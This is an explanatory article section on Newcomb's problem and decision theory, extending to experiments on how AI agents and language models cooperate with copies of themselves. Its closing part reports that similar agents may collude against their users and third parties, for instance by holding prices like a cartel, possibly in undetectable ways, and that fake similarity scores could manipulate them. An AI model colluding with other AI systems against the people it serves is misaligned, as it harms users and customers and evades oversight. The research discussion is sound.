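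If the player doesn't know her group, her credence that the predictor is right will equal its accuracy even if she knows all the other figures. Such ignorance is plausible if the groups depend on brain volume or gene variants. Alternatively, she may know her group but not how its members tend to choose, in which case her own choice is evidence about them. Neal calculates what she should believe if the predictor is right 70% of the time and she starts with no opinion about either group. If the two groups are the same size, her credence that the predictor is right about her is exactly 0.7. If they contain 80% and 20% of the population, it is about 0.72 in the larger group and 0.63 in the smaller.

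Private knowledge is the biggest threat. A player may think of an argument for taking both boxes that seems original, and doubt that the predictor allowed for people like her. In one of Neal's calculations, her credence falls to 0.56 if she belongs to a 20% minority that the predictor knows nothing about.

Neal counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if this credence stays close to the announced accuracy. This condition is stricter than the dispute requires, because EDT favours one box whenever the player's credences that the predictor is right, given that she takes one box and given that she takes both, average more than 0.5005. In the most lopsided case Neal calculates, those credences are 0.769 and 0.287. Their average is 0.528, so EDT and CDT still disagree. Neal has met the challenge to describe a coherent case, although nobody knows how many real players would have suitable beliefs.

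### One prediction for everyone

Neal thinks players in this situation should take both boxes, and offers an "impersonal" version to make this easier to see. The predictor now makes one prediction for a whole town. If most people there would take one box, everybody's box 2 contains the million, and otherwise everybody's is empty. Players know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and consider the two equally likely. For a typical resident, taking one box raises the credence that the share is 80% to

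(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So V is $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. But everyone in a town gets boxes with the same contents, so the two-boxers there always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Neal concludes that one-boxers in this case cannot ask two-boxers why they aren't rich.

That is true within a town, but not if one pools a town of each kind, with 1,000 people in each:

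| | Town with 800 one-boxers | Town with 200 one-boxers | Average over both towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $1,000,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Two-boxers | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $201,000 |

A one-boxer can reply that the players don't know which town they are in, so the last column is the relevant one.

Neal's main argument starts from a smoking gene that affects the rule people use to make choices but not their desires. The tickle defence does not apply in this case, but Neal thinks a person should still smoke. The two Newcomb problems have the same structure but more complicated causes. For example, in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, residents' choices might depend on their religion, the books they grew up with or their skill at logic. Neal argues that a player who knew exactly how these causes linked her choice to the prediction would take both boxes, whatever the links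 were, so she should also take both when she doesn't know. On this view, people favour one box partly because they cannot picture so many possible causes.

Ahmed rejects the last step of such arguments. Before the player learns about the causes, her choice is a sign of what is in the box, and afterwards it is not, so she faces two different problems and may answer them differently. Neal's realistic details show that this disagreement can arise over a questionnaire and some bribed actors, without a Being, but they don't resolve it.

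### When the player might be the prediction

A predictor could not be right 99.99% of the time by sorting players into groups, because a player's decision may depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or her pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could account for such chance events. The argument also assumes functionalism, the view that a simulation that thinks as she does is conscious as she is. If so, she cannot tell while deliberating whether she is the real player or the simulation.

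If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that in either case she wants the real player to get the money. Taking one box costs the real player $1,000 if she is real and gains the real player $1,000,000 if she is simulated, whatever the other one does. So

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

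| Credence s | Causal advantage of one box |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $499,500 |
| 0.1 | $99,100 |
| 0.01 | $9,010 |
| 0.001 | $1 |
| 0.0005 | −$499.50 |

With one simulation and one real player, Neal sets s at 0.5, far above the break-even credence of 1/1,001, so CDT recommends taking one box. A player who thought it only 1% likely that the predictor used a simulation might put s at about 0.005, and CDT would still recommend one box.

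The result depends on the simulation's motives. If the simulation cares only about what happens to itself, it gains nothing from its choice, and the player should decide as if she were real and take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who is never sure whether she is real or simulated. The result also depends on how the predictor works. CDT would recommend taking one box against a predictor that simulates people and both boxes against an equally accurate one that sorts them into groups. A causal decision theorist can accept this difference, because the choice might cause the million to be there only if the predictor simulates people.

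If the predictor runs three imperfect simulations and goes with the majority, the best plan is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which earns the real player eight cents more on average than always taking one box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines more generally whether changing agents' beliefs about where they are could lead CDT to the policy that was best in advance.

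### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never leaves with less than he brought. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a game in which a follower of CDT pays to lose. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would *not* buy, and both of them think her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer's gains and losses are

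| | Predicted B1 | Predicted B2 | Predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys, it contains money only if she was wrong, so on average he gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT tells him to buy nothing. CDT uses his present credences about the boxes. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that she predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, and likewise for B2, so

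P(money in B1) + P(money in B2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

At least one of these probabilities must be 0.5 or more, and buying that box has a causal value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. So he buys it and loses $0.25 on average.

The reasoning resembles Ahmed's second bet on entangled particles, but it needs no special beliefs about physics. The seller's predictions don't have to be very accurate either. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The better-looking box then seems worth at least 5 cents more than its price, and the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average.

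In a longer version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that on Tuesday he will follow CDT and buy a box. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event and expects it to lose him 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents. This is a sure loss, which he could have avoided by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of offers that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

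### How a causal decision theorist might keep the money

Most people choose in patterns even when it hurts them, which weakens any claim by the buyer that no one can predict him. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million.

The buyer might toss a coin to choose between the boxes. If the seller cannot predict the coin, the box he buys contains money at least half the time, and he makes at least 50 cents on average. CDT permits the coin toss when the boxes look equally good but never requires it, so a buyer who settles ties alphabetically still loses. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees him take out a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose his dollar, so he would choose without it.

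Some causal decision theorists let an agent's credences change during deliberation. As the buyer leans towards B1, he becomes more confident that B1 is empty, and B2 looks better. If he leans towards buying nothing, both boxes look full. A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best to someone who is sure of making it, and none of his three options is ratifiable. More deliberation won't lead him to keep his dollar, because his probabilities that B1 is full and that B2 is full always add up to at least 1.

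Suppose he has no exact credences but allows a range of probabilities, including some on which B1 is probably empty and some on which B2 is. If he judges each option by its worst case, he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where that choice is better in every state. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this change would work. The drawback is that he turns down both B1 and B2 although he believes at least one contains $3.

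Another proposal is to follow on Tuesday whatever plan CDT would have chosen on Monday. This saves the 20 cents but doesn't help in the one-day game. It also makes the choice depend on trivial details. If a player happened to decide whether to eat a peppermint before the Being examined her, her earliest plan would include taking one box, but without that earlier decision she would take both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the one-day game "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but it is much less damaging to two-boxing. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) lists four families of theory that all recommend taking both boxes because doing so is better in every state. They differ on cases where no option is better in every state. One of them, which Weatherson attributes to Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson, recommends following EDT in such cases. No option in the seller's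 table is better than another in every column, so an agent following a theory of this kind, extended to three options, would keep the dollar.

### Newcomb insurance

In his 2014 book, Ahmed uses another case against CDT, called Newcomb insurance, in which the player makes a sequence of decisions. No option is best in every state, so CDT's advice depends on credences that shift as the player decides.

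Neal replies that, unlike the standard problem, this one could not occur without fantastic technology. If the predictor simulates the player, CDT may give unstable advice, but Neal holds that reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision. The player's own reasoning might become a kind of coin toss, for example, as if she had decided by adding up the digits of her phone number. The objection about technology would not apply to the seller of boxes, who only needs to predict people slightly better than chance.

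### When the evidentialist pays

Followers of EDT can lose money too. In the termite letter problem described earlier, they pay and followers of FDT refuse. The problem is called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". According to *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because the sender threatens nobody. In an earlier version, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), the victim is an AI system that trades shares. It assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. If there is no scandal, which is likely, an honest researcher who has read the system's source code can extract vast sums from it.

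Suppose 1,000 homeowners would pay the $1,000 on receiving the termite letter and 1,000 would refuse, and that a tenth of each group have termites:

| | Who gets the letter | Average loss among those who get it | Average loss in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | The 900 without termites | $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Refusers | The 100 with termites | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

The sender collects $900,000 from the payers and nothing from the refusers. But a payer who compares herself only with other people who received the letter will find that the refusers are far worse off.

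A defender of EDT could say that the sender arranged this by choosing who gets a letter. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, constructs a game that avoids the objection. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets her nothing extra. A predictor who foresees her choice then sets a light:

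- If the box contains the cheque and he predicted that she would take it for free, he turns the light on.
- If it contains the bill and he predicted that she would pay, he turns the light off.
- Otherwise he tosses a coin to set the light.

She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look. If the predictor is always right, the evidential values after looking are

| | Light on | Light off |
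|---|---|---|
| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |
| Pay $3,000 for it | $3,000 | −$3,667 |

An EDT agent would therefore pay for the box whatever the light showed, and lose $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, which makes her average loss $1,000. A CDT agent always takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Wells thinks this comparison is fair because the same coin determined what was in everyone's box, whereas in Newcomb's problem the predictor gave one-boxers better boxes.

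Ahmed objects that the two players differ before they choose, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson answers that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. If the difference makes the comparison unfair in Wells's game, one-boxers cannot use their winnings in Newcomb's problem as an argument either.

### Better off than whom?

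Weatherson adds a game in which which theory makes players richer depends on a payoff that neither theory uses in the choice they disagree about. A player sees whether a coin landed heads or tails and says "up" or "down". A demon, who has already predicted her strategy, hears this and guesses how the coin landed. After heads, every theory recommends "up". After tails, EDT recommends "down", because a player whose strategy the demon has predicted correctly can expect 44 from "down" and 34 from "up". The demon can then always tell how the coin landed, so the player gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, or 42 on average. A player who follows a causal theory that Weatherson takes from Dmitri Gallow says "up" both times. The demon learns nothing about the coin from her answer, so she gets 40, 400, 40 or 28 with equal probability, or 127 on average.

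The 400 is the prize when the coin lands heads and the demon guesses wrong. If it were below 60, EDT would do better on average. But lowering it from 400 to 50 would not change either theory's advice, since both recommend "up" after heads in either case. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise argues that evidentialists' greater wealth in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalise.

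In Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail, the answer also depends on whom one compares. With a Being that is right 99% of the time and the homeowners above, the people who come out ahead are

| People compared | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Those whose box or house was in the same state | Two-boxers, by $1,000 | Refusers, by $1,000 if the house is sound (otherwise a tie) |
| Everyone who faces the problem | One-boxers, by $979,000 | Refusers, by $900 |
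| Those who had the same evidence when they chose | One-boxers, by $979,000 | Payers, by $999,000 |

CDT recommends the winning choice in both columns of the first row, FDT does so in the second row, and EDT in the third. Sjölander's policy-maker, who wants the highest average for a whole population, would use the second row. Someone who has already received the letter may see no reason to care about homeowners who never got one, while a causal decision theorist will say that only people with the same kind of house had the same chances. Followers of each theory can therefore claim to do better. To settle the dispute, they would need an independent reason to hold fixed the state of the world, the evidence, or neither.

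## Artificial agents facing copies of themselves (2021 to 2026)

People meet an exact twin facing the same choice only in thought experiments, but software can easily meet one, because anyone can run a program twice. Many of the AI agents that now shop, trade and negotiate for their users rely on the same few large language models. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that users prefer the few most capable models, and that even models from different companies make similar errors and strategic choices. An agent therefore has a fair chance of dealing with another that reasons much like it.

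### Learning what each act is worth

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. One common kind of program estimates how much reward each act brings, updates those estimates from experience, and mostly picks the act with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues asked what such a program does when its rewards also depend on its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks each act. In their example, if a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, careful driving may look best. But once other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they start to cut in front of it.

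In their version of Newcomb's problem, the small prize is 5 and the large one is 10. The predictor knows the policy but not which act the agent will draw from it. If the agent takes one box with probability p, box 2 is full with probability p, so the average rewards are

- taking one box: 10p
- taking both boxes: 10p + 5
- following the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But whatever p is, taking both boxes earns the learner 5 more than taking one, so it takes both boxes increasingly often and ends up earning 5.

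Bell and colleagues proved that a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if its estimates become accurate and it comes to pick only the acts with the highest estimates. A policy is ratifiable if every act the learner still takes is the best one for an agent with that policy. A learner that keeps trying every act now and then therefore cannot settle on one-boxing. A learner that stopped experimenting early could go on taking one box, because it would never discover the extra 5.

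A learning agent can also do badly in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Against an opponent that has the same policy and cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p on average and defecting earns 2p + 1. The learner and its copy therefore both drift towards defection and end up with 1 point each instead of 2. In general, a policy is ratifiable against an opponent with the same policy exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing its strategy alone.

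Trial and error can also lead to the advice of EDT. If the predictor foresees the *act* with a fixed accuracy R, taking one box earns 10R on average and taking both earns 15 − 10R. The learner then settles on one box if R is above 0.75, because the averages it learns are the conditional expectations that EDT uses. Likewise, two copies that used the same random numbers would always act alike, and each would find that cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. The learner's random experiments work like the coin toss that distinguished the box from an ordinary effect. They remove the correlation only if the predictor or the copy does not share the randomness.

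In a version of the Damascus story, an agent earns 10 if it avoids Death, who knows its policy. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always goes to the city it estimates to be better, apart from rare experiments, cannot do this and never settles. Another kind of learner varies its probabilities smoothly with its estimates and slowly becomes less random. In simulations of a similar problem, where the agent earns 5 in Aleppo even if Death is there, this second kind reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

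### Comparing whole policies

A learner could estimate the value of each policy instead of each act. Bell and colleagues report that earlier studies usually found that such learners came to follow EDT.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses cannot fully describe the true world. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it judges each policy by its worst case among the hypotheses the agent allows.

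In their Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1 and the closed one $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy R predicts one-boxing with probability p(2R − 1) + (1 − R), so the average winnings are

10 × [p(2R − 1) + (1 − R)] + (1 − p)

Raising p increases this total if 10(2R − 1) is greater than 1, so R must be above 0.55. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above that level and both boxes when it was below.

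The experiment did not test learning, since Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Any agent that compared policies by their expected reward would have made the same choice, because chance was the only remaining uncertainty. They also say that their agent takes one box for the correct reason, whereas EDT misjudges the causal structure. But EDT also recommends one box here, so showing a difference would require a case like the smoking gene.

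### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies embedded agents, whose hypotheses describe a whole universe that includes them. Theories of learning usually treat an agent's policy instead as separate from the world it learns about. An embedded agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its beliefs about itself and about others can be correlated.

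For example, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma above might have these credences before it decides:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 0.8, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it defects, the other cooperates with probability 0.2, so defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. It therefore cooperates, as EDT recommends. An agent that treated its choice as separate from the world would assign probability 0.5 to the other's cooperation either way. It would defect, because cooperating would then be worth 1 and defecting 2.

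Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent should expect such correlations because it should favour simple hypotheses. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces something. The similarity between an agent and its surroundings is then, up to a constant, roughly

K(agent) + K(surroundings) − K(both together)

If an agent's surroundings contain a copy of it, a program for the agent and its surroundings is hardly longer than a program for the surroundings alone. A prior that favors shorter programs therefore gives extra weight to worlds in which agents resemble one another. Meulemans and colleagues proved that every such prior makes some agents and surroundings as strongly correlated as one likes. The theorem does not establish how similar two particular agents are.

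The agent's predictions become accurate if the true universe is among its hypotheses. That is hard to ensure when the other agents are also learning. If the first agent adds the second agent's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change. The second agent must then add that new policy to its hypotheses, which may change the second agent's best policy, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this regress by constructing a set of hypotheses that already includes agents who use that same set. No computer could run the resulting ideal agent exactly, but they see language models that predict both their own actions and what follows as a practical counterpart.

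They also proved that agents of this type come close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about similarity. Reaching an equilibrium that reflects the true similarities requires further conditions. For instance, an agent that always defects might never learn that if it had cooperated, its copy would have too.

### Asking models about Newcomb's problem

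Language models learn first from text, and often then from scores that people or other programs give their answers. Oesterheld (2019) shows that when an agent's goal is a high score from an overseer, its choices depend on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. If the overseer follows CDT and scores each choice before anyone opens box 2, taking both boxes always scores higher, so the agent will take both. Training could therefore lead a model to act according to one decision theory without anyone intending it.

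*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2025), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, tests how well models reason about such problems and which theory they favour. Some questions are directly about dealing with a similar agent. The main finding is that more capable models view EDT more favourably. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic reported the same pattern in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the company's tests of the model.

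One explanation is that better reasoning leads to EDT. Professional philosophers know the arguments well and lean towards taking both boxes, which is some evidence against this. More capable models also tend to be newer and to have been trained on different text and with different scoring. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found that a model's maker was a better predictor of its willingness to cooperate than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Those games did not measure decision theory, but the result shows how much a model's strategic habits can depend on its training.

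### A stated degree of similarity

Kundu and colleagues measured what models do when told how similar their opponent is to them. They gave each model the rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma above and told it to maximise its own points. The prompt then said that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours", explained that this referred to how the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem, and added that the other agent had the same information. The model replied with a probability of cooperating.

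They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected 10 answers from each model at each level:

| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from none to 100%, reaching 100% somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% at a similarity of 80%, then falls to zero |
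| GPT-4o (from 2024) | Mixes cooperation and defection at every level, with a slow rise |

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, so for most of the models, cooperation depended on the stated score. Ten answers give only a rough rate (a figure of 70% could easily be off by 15 points), but the main differences are far larger than this error.

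The models' written reasoning helps explain the exceptions. GPT 5.4 mini typically noted only that defecting was better whatever the other did. In one answer at 100% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 argued that an identical reasoner would also see that defecting was dominant, so both would defect. A causal decision theorist playing against a twin would agree. This argument becomes more convincing as similarity rises, which may be why Claude stopped cooperating at the highest scores.

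### Why the threshold is one half

With these payoffs, cooperating costs an agent 1 point whatever the other does: it gets 2 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of 1 if the other defects. The other's cooperation is worth 2 points to it, again whatever it does itself. Let b be the amount by which choosing to cooperate, instead of defecting, raises the probability that the other cooperates. The evidential gain from cooperating is then

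2b − 1

which is positive when b is above 1/2. Under CDT, b is zero, so cooperating always loses a point.

A score of 60% can be read in two ways, which give different values of b. In most models' answers, it meant a 60% chance that the other agent would do the same and a 40% chance that it would decide independently. Then b is 0.6, and cooperating is better. In a few answers, the 40% was the chance that the other agent would do the opposite. Then b is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. On this reading, cooperating is better only if the score is above 75%. With scores in steps of ten percentage points, the first reading favours cooperation from 60% and the second from 80%. The same two scores are the ends of the range in which the six models completed their switch. The second reading was rare, so it probably explains only part of the spread.

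Kundu and colleagues turn the first reading into an equilibrium concept. Suppose that both players use the same strategy and one considers changing it. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the other player stays put. In a *similarity equilibrium*, the other makes the same change with probability b, and the strategy is stable if no change would pay:

- If both cooperate, each gets 2. Switching to defection would give b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b, which is no better than 2 if b is at least 1/2.
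- If both defect, each gets 1. Switching to cooperation would give b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0 = 2b, which is no better than 1 if b is at most 1/2.

Mutual cooperation is therefore stable above 1/2, and mutual defection is not. Mixed strategies don't change this, because any increase in the probability of cooperating raises the expected payoff proportionally. The concept gives the Nash equilibrium at b = 0 and, at b = 1, the best outcome two players can reach by acting alike, which is what Hofstadter's superrational players aim for.

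Changing the payoffs tests whether models calculate this way. The threshold falls to 1/5 if the other's cooperation is worth 5 points instead of 2, and to 1/10 if it is worth 10. With these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate at much lower similarity scores, and their cooperation rates reached nearly 100% at similarities of 10% to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold at 1/2, made no important difference. Gemini also switched to cooperation more sharply when it had more time to reason.

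The calculation predicts less well when there are three players. Each can keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. A contributor loses half a point overall but gains half a point from each other player who contributes, so the threshold is again 1/2. But only Gemini contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed. Kundu and colleagues note that at 50% similarity, the chance that both others follow is only 25%. By their own model this should not matter, because each follower adds half a point whether or not the other follows.

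### Scores that mean nothing

A follower of EDT should consider what the similarity score is based on. Kundu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of the models, telling them which test produced the score. The tests ranged from Newcomb-like questions and moral dilemmas to everyday interests. In two control conditions, the score compared random die rolls or coin tosses unrelated to either agent.

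Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Gemini and Claude cooperated on the strength of high random scores much as they did with the others. (GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated, so its behaviour shows nothing about whether it noticed.)

Cooperating because of a random score is a mistake under both theories. A match between two strings of coin tosses is no evidence about what the other agent will do, so b does not change. Gemini and Claude may therefore have responded to the word "similar" more than to any evidence of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable.

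The models were also generous judges of similarity. When Kundu and colleagues showed a model another's answers and explanations, the scores it gave were high even where the two often answered differently, as on a very difficult academic exam. Kundu and colleagues then let the models play one another using measured scores. If everyone defected the average payoff would be 1, and if everyone cooperated it would be 2:

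| Basis of the score | Score from a fixed formula | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like questions | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Academic exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the exam, the models were better off on average because they overestimated their similarity. Two agents that overestimate their similarity can both benefit if both cooperate. But an agent that overestimates its similarity to GPT 5.4 mini gets 0, while GPT 5.4 mini gets 3.

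### Shared reasoning and shared identity

Two agents running on the same language model can make different choices, because software usually picks each word of an answer at random, using probabilities that the model calculates. If a model cooperates 70% of the time and its runs are independent, two runs make the same choice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. An agent that already knows the 70% figure learns nothing more about the other run from its own choice.

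If the agent instead considers every rate of cooperation among its runs, from 0 to 100%, equally likely, then its own cooperation raises the probability that the other run cooperates to 2/3, and its defection lowers it to 1/3. The difference, b, is only 1/3, so an agent that treats its act as a random draw should defect even against an exact copy of itself. But if it is choosing a policy, and the copy will arrive at the same policy, it should cooperate. The same distinction between acts and policies determined what Bell and colleagues' learners did.

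Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) told models whether their opponent would reach the same conclusion. According to Kundu and colleagues, cooperation depended on whether a model expected shared reasoning, not on whether the two agents were the same model. This response makes sense under EDT, because being the same model matters only as evidence that the agents will make the same choice. It also makes sense under FDT to the extent that the agents reach the same conclusion because they run the same procedure.

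In these experiments, information about the agents' similarity came from the prompt. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents had to infer their similarity. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents saw either a full record of their dealings with each other or a record of how both had played against the same scripted characters. Meulemans and colleagues report that agents that planned optimally settled into stable cooperation where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. They explain this with their earlier theory, in which an agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too.

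The test with scripted characters is more informative because agents that have only played against the same third parties have no history with each other. Agents that have dealt with each other may cooperate for ordinary reasons, such as fear of retaliation.

### What a prompt can show

A model's rate of cooperation is, by itself, weak evidence of its decision theory. In Affonso's repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth and final round, when the other player could no longer respond. This looks like concern for its reputation, which is a causal reason to cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, perhaps because it valued fairness or did not apply the argument for defecting at the end.

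Kundu and colleagues use a single round, which rules out retaliation as a motive, and vary only the stated similarity, which makes general kindness an unlikely one. A second language model checked the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. It found that nearly all the models tried to maximize their own score, that they seldom mentioned the two players' total, and that up to 96% of answers at high similarity used superrational arguments. This is good evidence that several models can reason as EDT recommends, and do so when a prompt makes similarity the main feature of the problem.

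This is weaker evidence that the models have a decision theory that would guide them in other situations. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. A model with a settled commitment to either theory would choose the same way under both wordings. Kundu and colleagues also had to rewrite their prompt several times because models interpreted "similar" differently. The first version said only how similar the model was to its opponent, and some models took this to mean similarity in style or values.

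A defecting model is no easier to interpret. It may follow CDT, or it may disbelieve the prompt's description of its opponent. Its written reasoning might show which, but Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

Experiments with copies cannot distinguish EDT from FDT. Problems like the smoking gene or the termite letter could, but a model might repeat an answer from the philosophical literature that it would not act on with its user's money at stake. The results may also soon be out of date. Kundu and colleagues chose mostly inexpensive models and usually had them reason only briefly. Affonso found that over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

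### Programs that read each other

Copies can also cooperate without evidential reasoning if each can read the other's code. Levine describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and no defector can exploit them. But CliqueBot defects against a program that does the same thing and differs only in formatting.

FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if and only if it can prove, in a standard system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to face a regress, since each is waiting to prove something about the other. Barász, Christiano and colleagues showed that they cooperate all the same. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which says that if the system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself:

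1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of this statement exists, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can verify this fact about the two programs.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement. So the proof exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

A causal decision theorist could submit FairBot to play on her behalf, because the opposing program reads the one she submits and responds to it, so her choice influences what the opponent does. Against another FairBot, she gets 2 points by submitting FairBot and only 1 by submitting a program that always defects.

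Language models are currently far too complicated for anyone to prove such things about them. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need degrees of confidence about it before any proof is available.

### Whose cooperation?

If two people each send an agent to negotiate, both may be better off when the agents recognise that they reason alike and avoid a wasteful conflict. In the experiment, two users whose agents cooperate get 2 points each instead of 1. But the Prisoner's Dilemma counts only the players' payoffs, and other people may lose when the players cooperate.

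One of Kundu and colleagues' other games shows how. Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that price. If not, both must sell at the lower price, and the cheaper seller earns 2 more than that price while the other earns 2 less. Ordinary game theory predicts that the sellers will undercut each other until both charge 2. Suppose instead that both charge 5 and one considers charging 4. If the other would make the same change with probability b, undercutting earns

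b × 4 + (1 − b) × 6 = 6 − 2b

Keeping the price at 5 is at least as good once b reaches 1/2, and above 2/3 it is the only equilibrium. Gemini and DeepSeek behaved much as they had in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that DeepSeek mostly undercut at 100% similarity. Holding the price at 5 is cooperation for the sellers, but for their customers it amounts to a cartel, which the two agents can form without communicating.

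Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their own users as well as third parties. They add that widespread similarity could make many systems fail at once, for example in financial markets, and that someone could manipulate an agent with a made-up similarity score. An agent that believes a false claim of 95% similarity may cooperate with an opponent that plans to defect. Levine thinks that agents able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for in ways humans could neither match nor detect.

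Training every agent to follow CDT would remove one route to collusion, because such agents would undercut each other in a single-round game however alike they were. It would also remove the benefits of cooperation where it harms nobody. Collusion would still be possible in other ways. Agents that follow CDT can keep prices high when undercutting would bring retaliation, and Affonso cites experiments in which simple reinforcement learners learned on their own to collude on prices.
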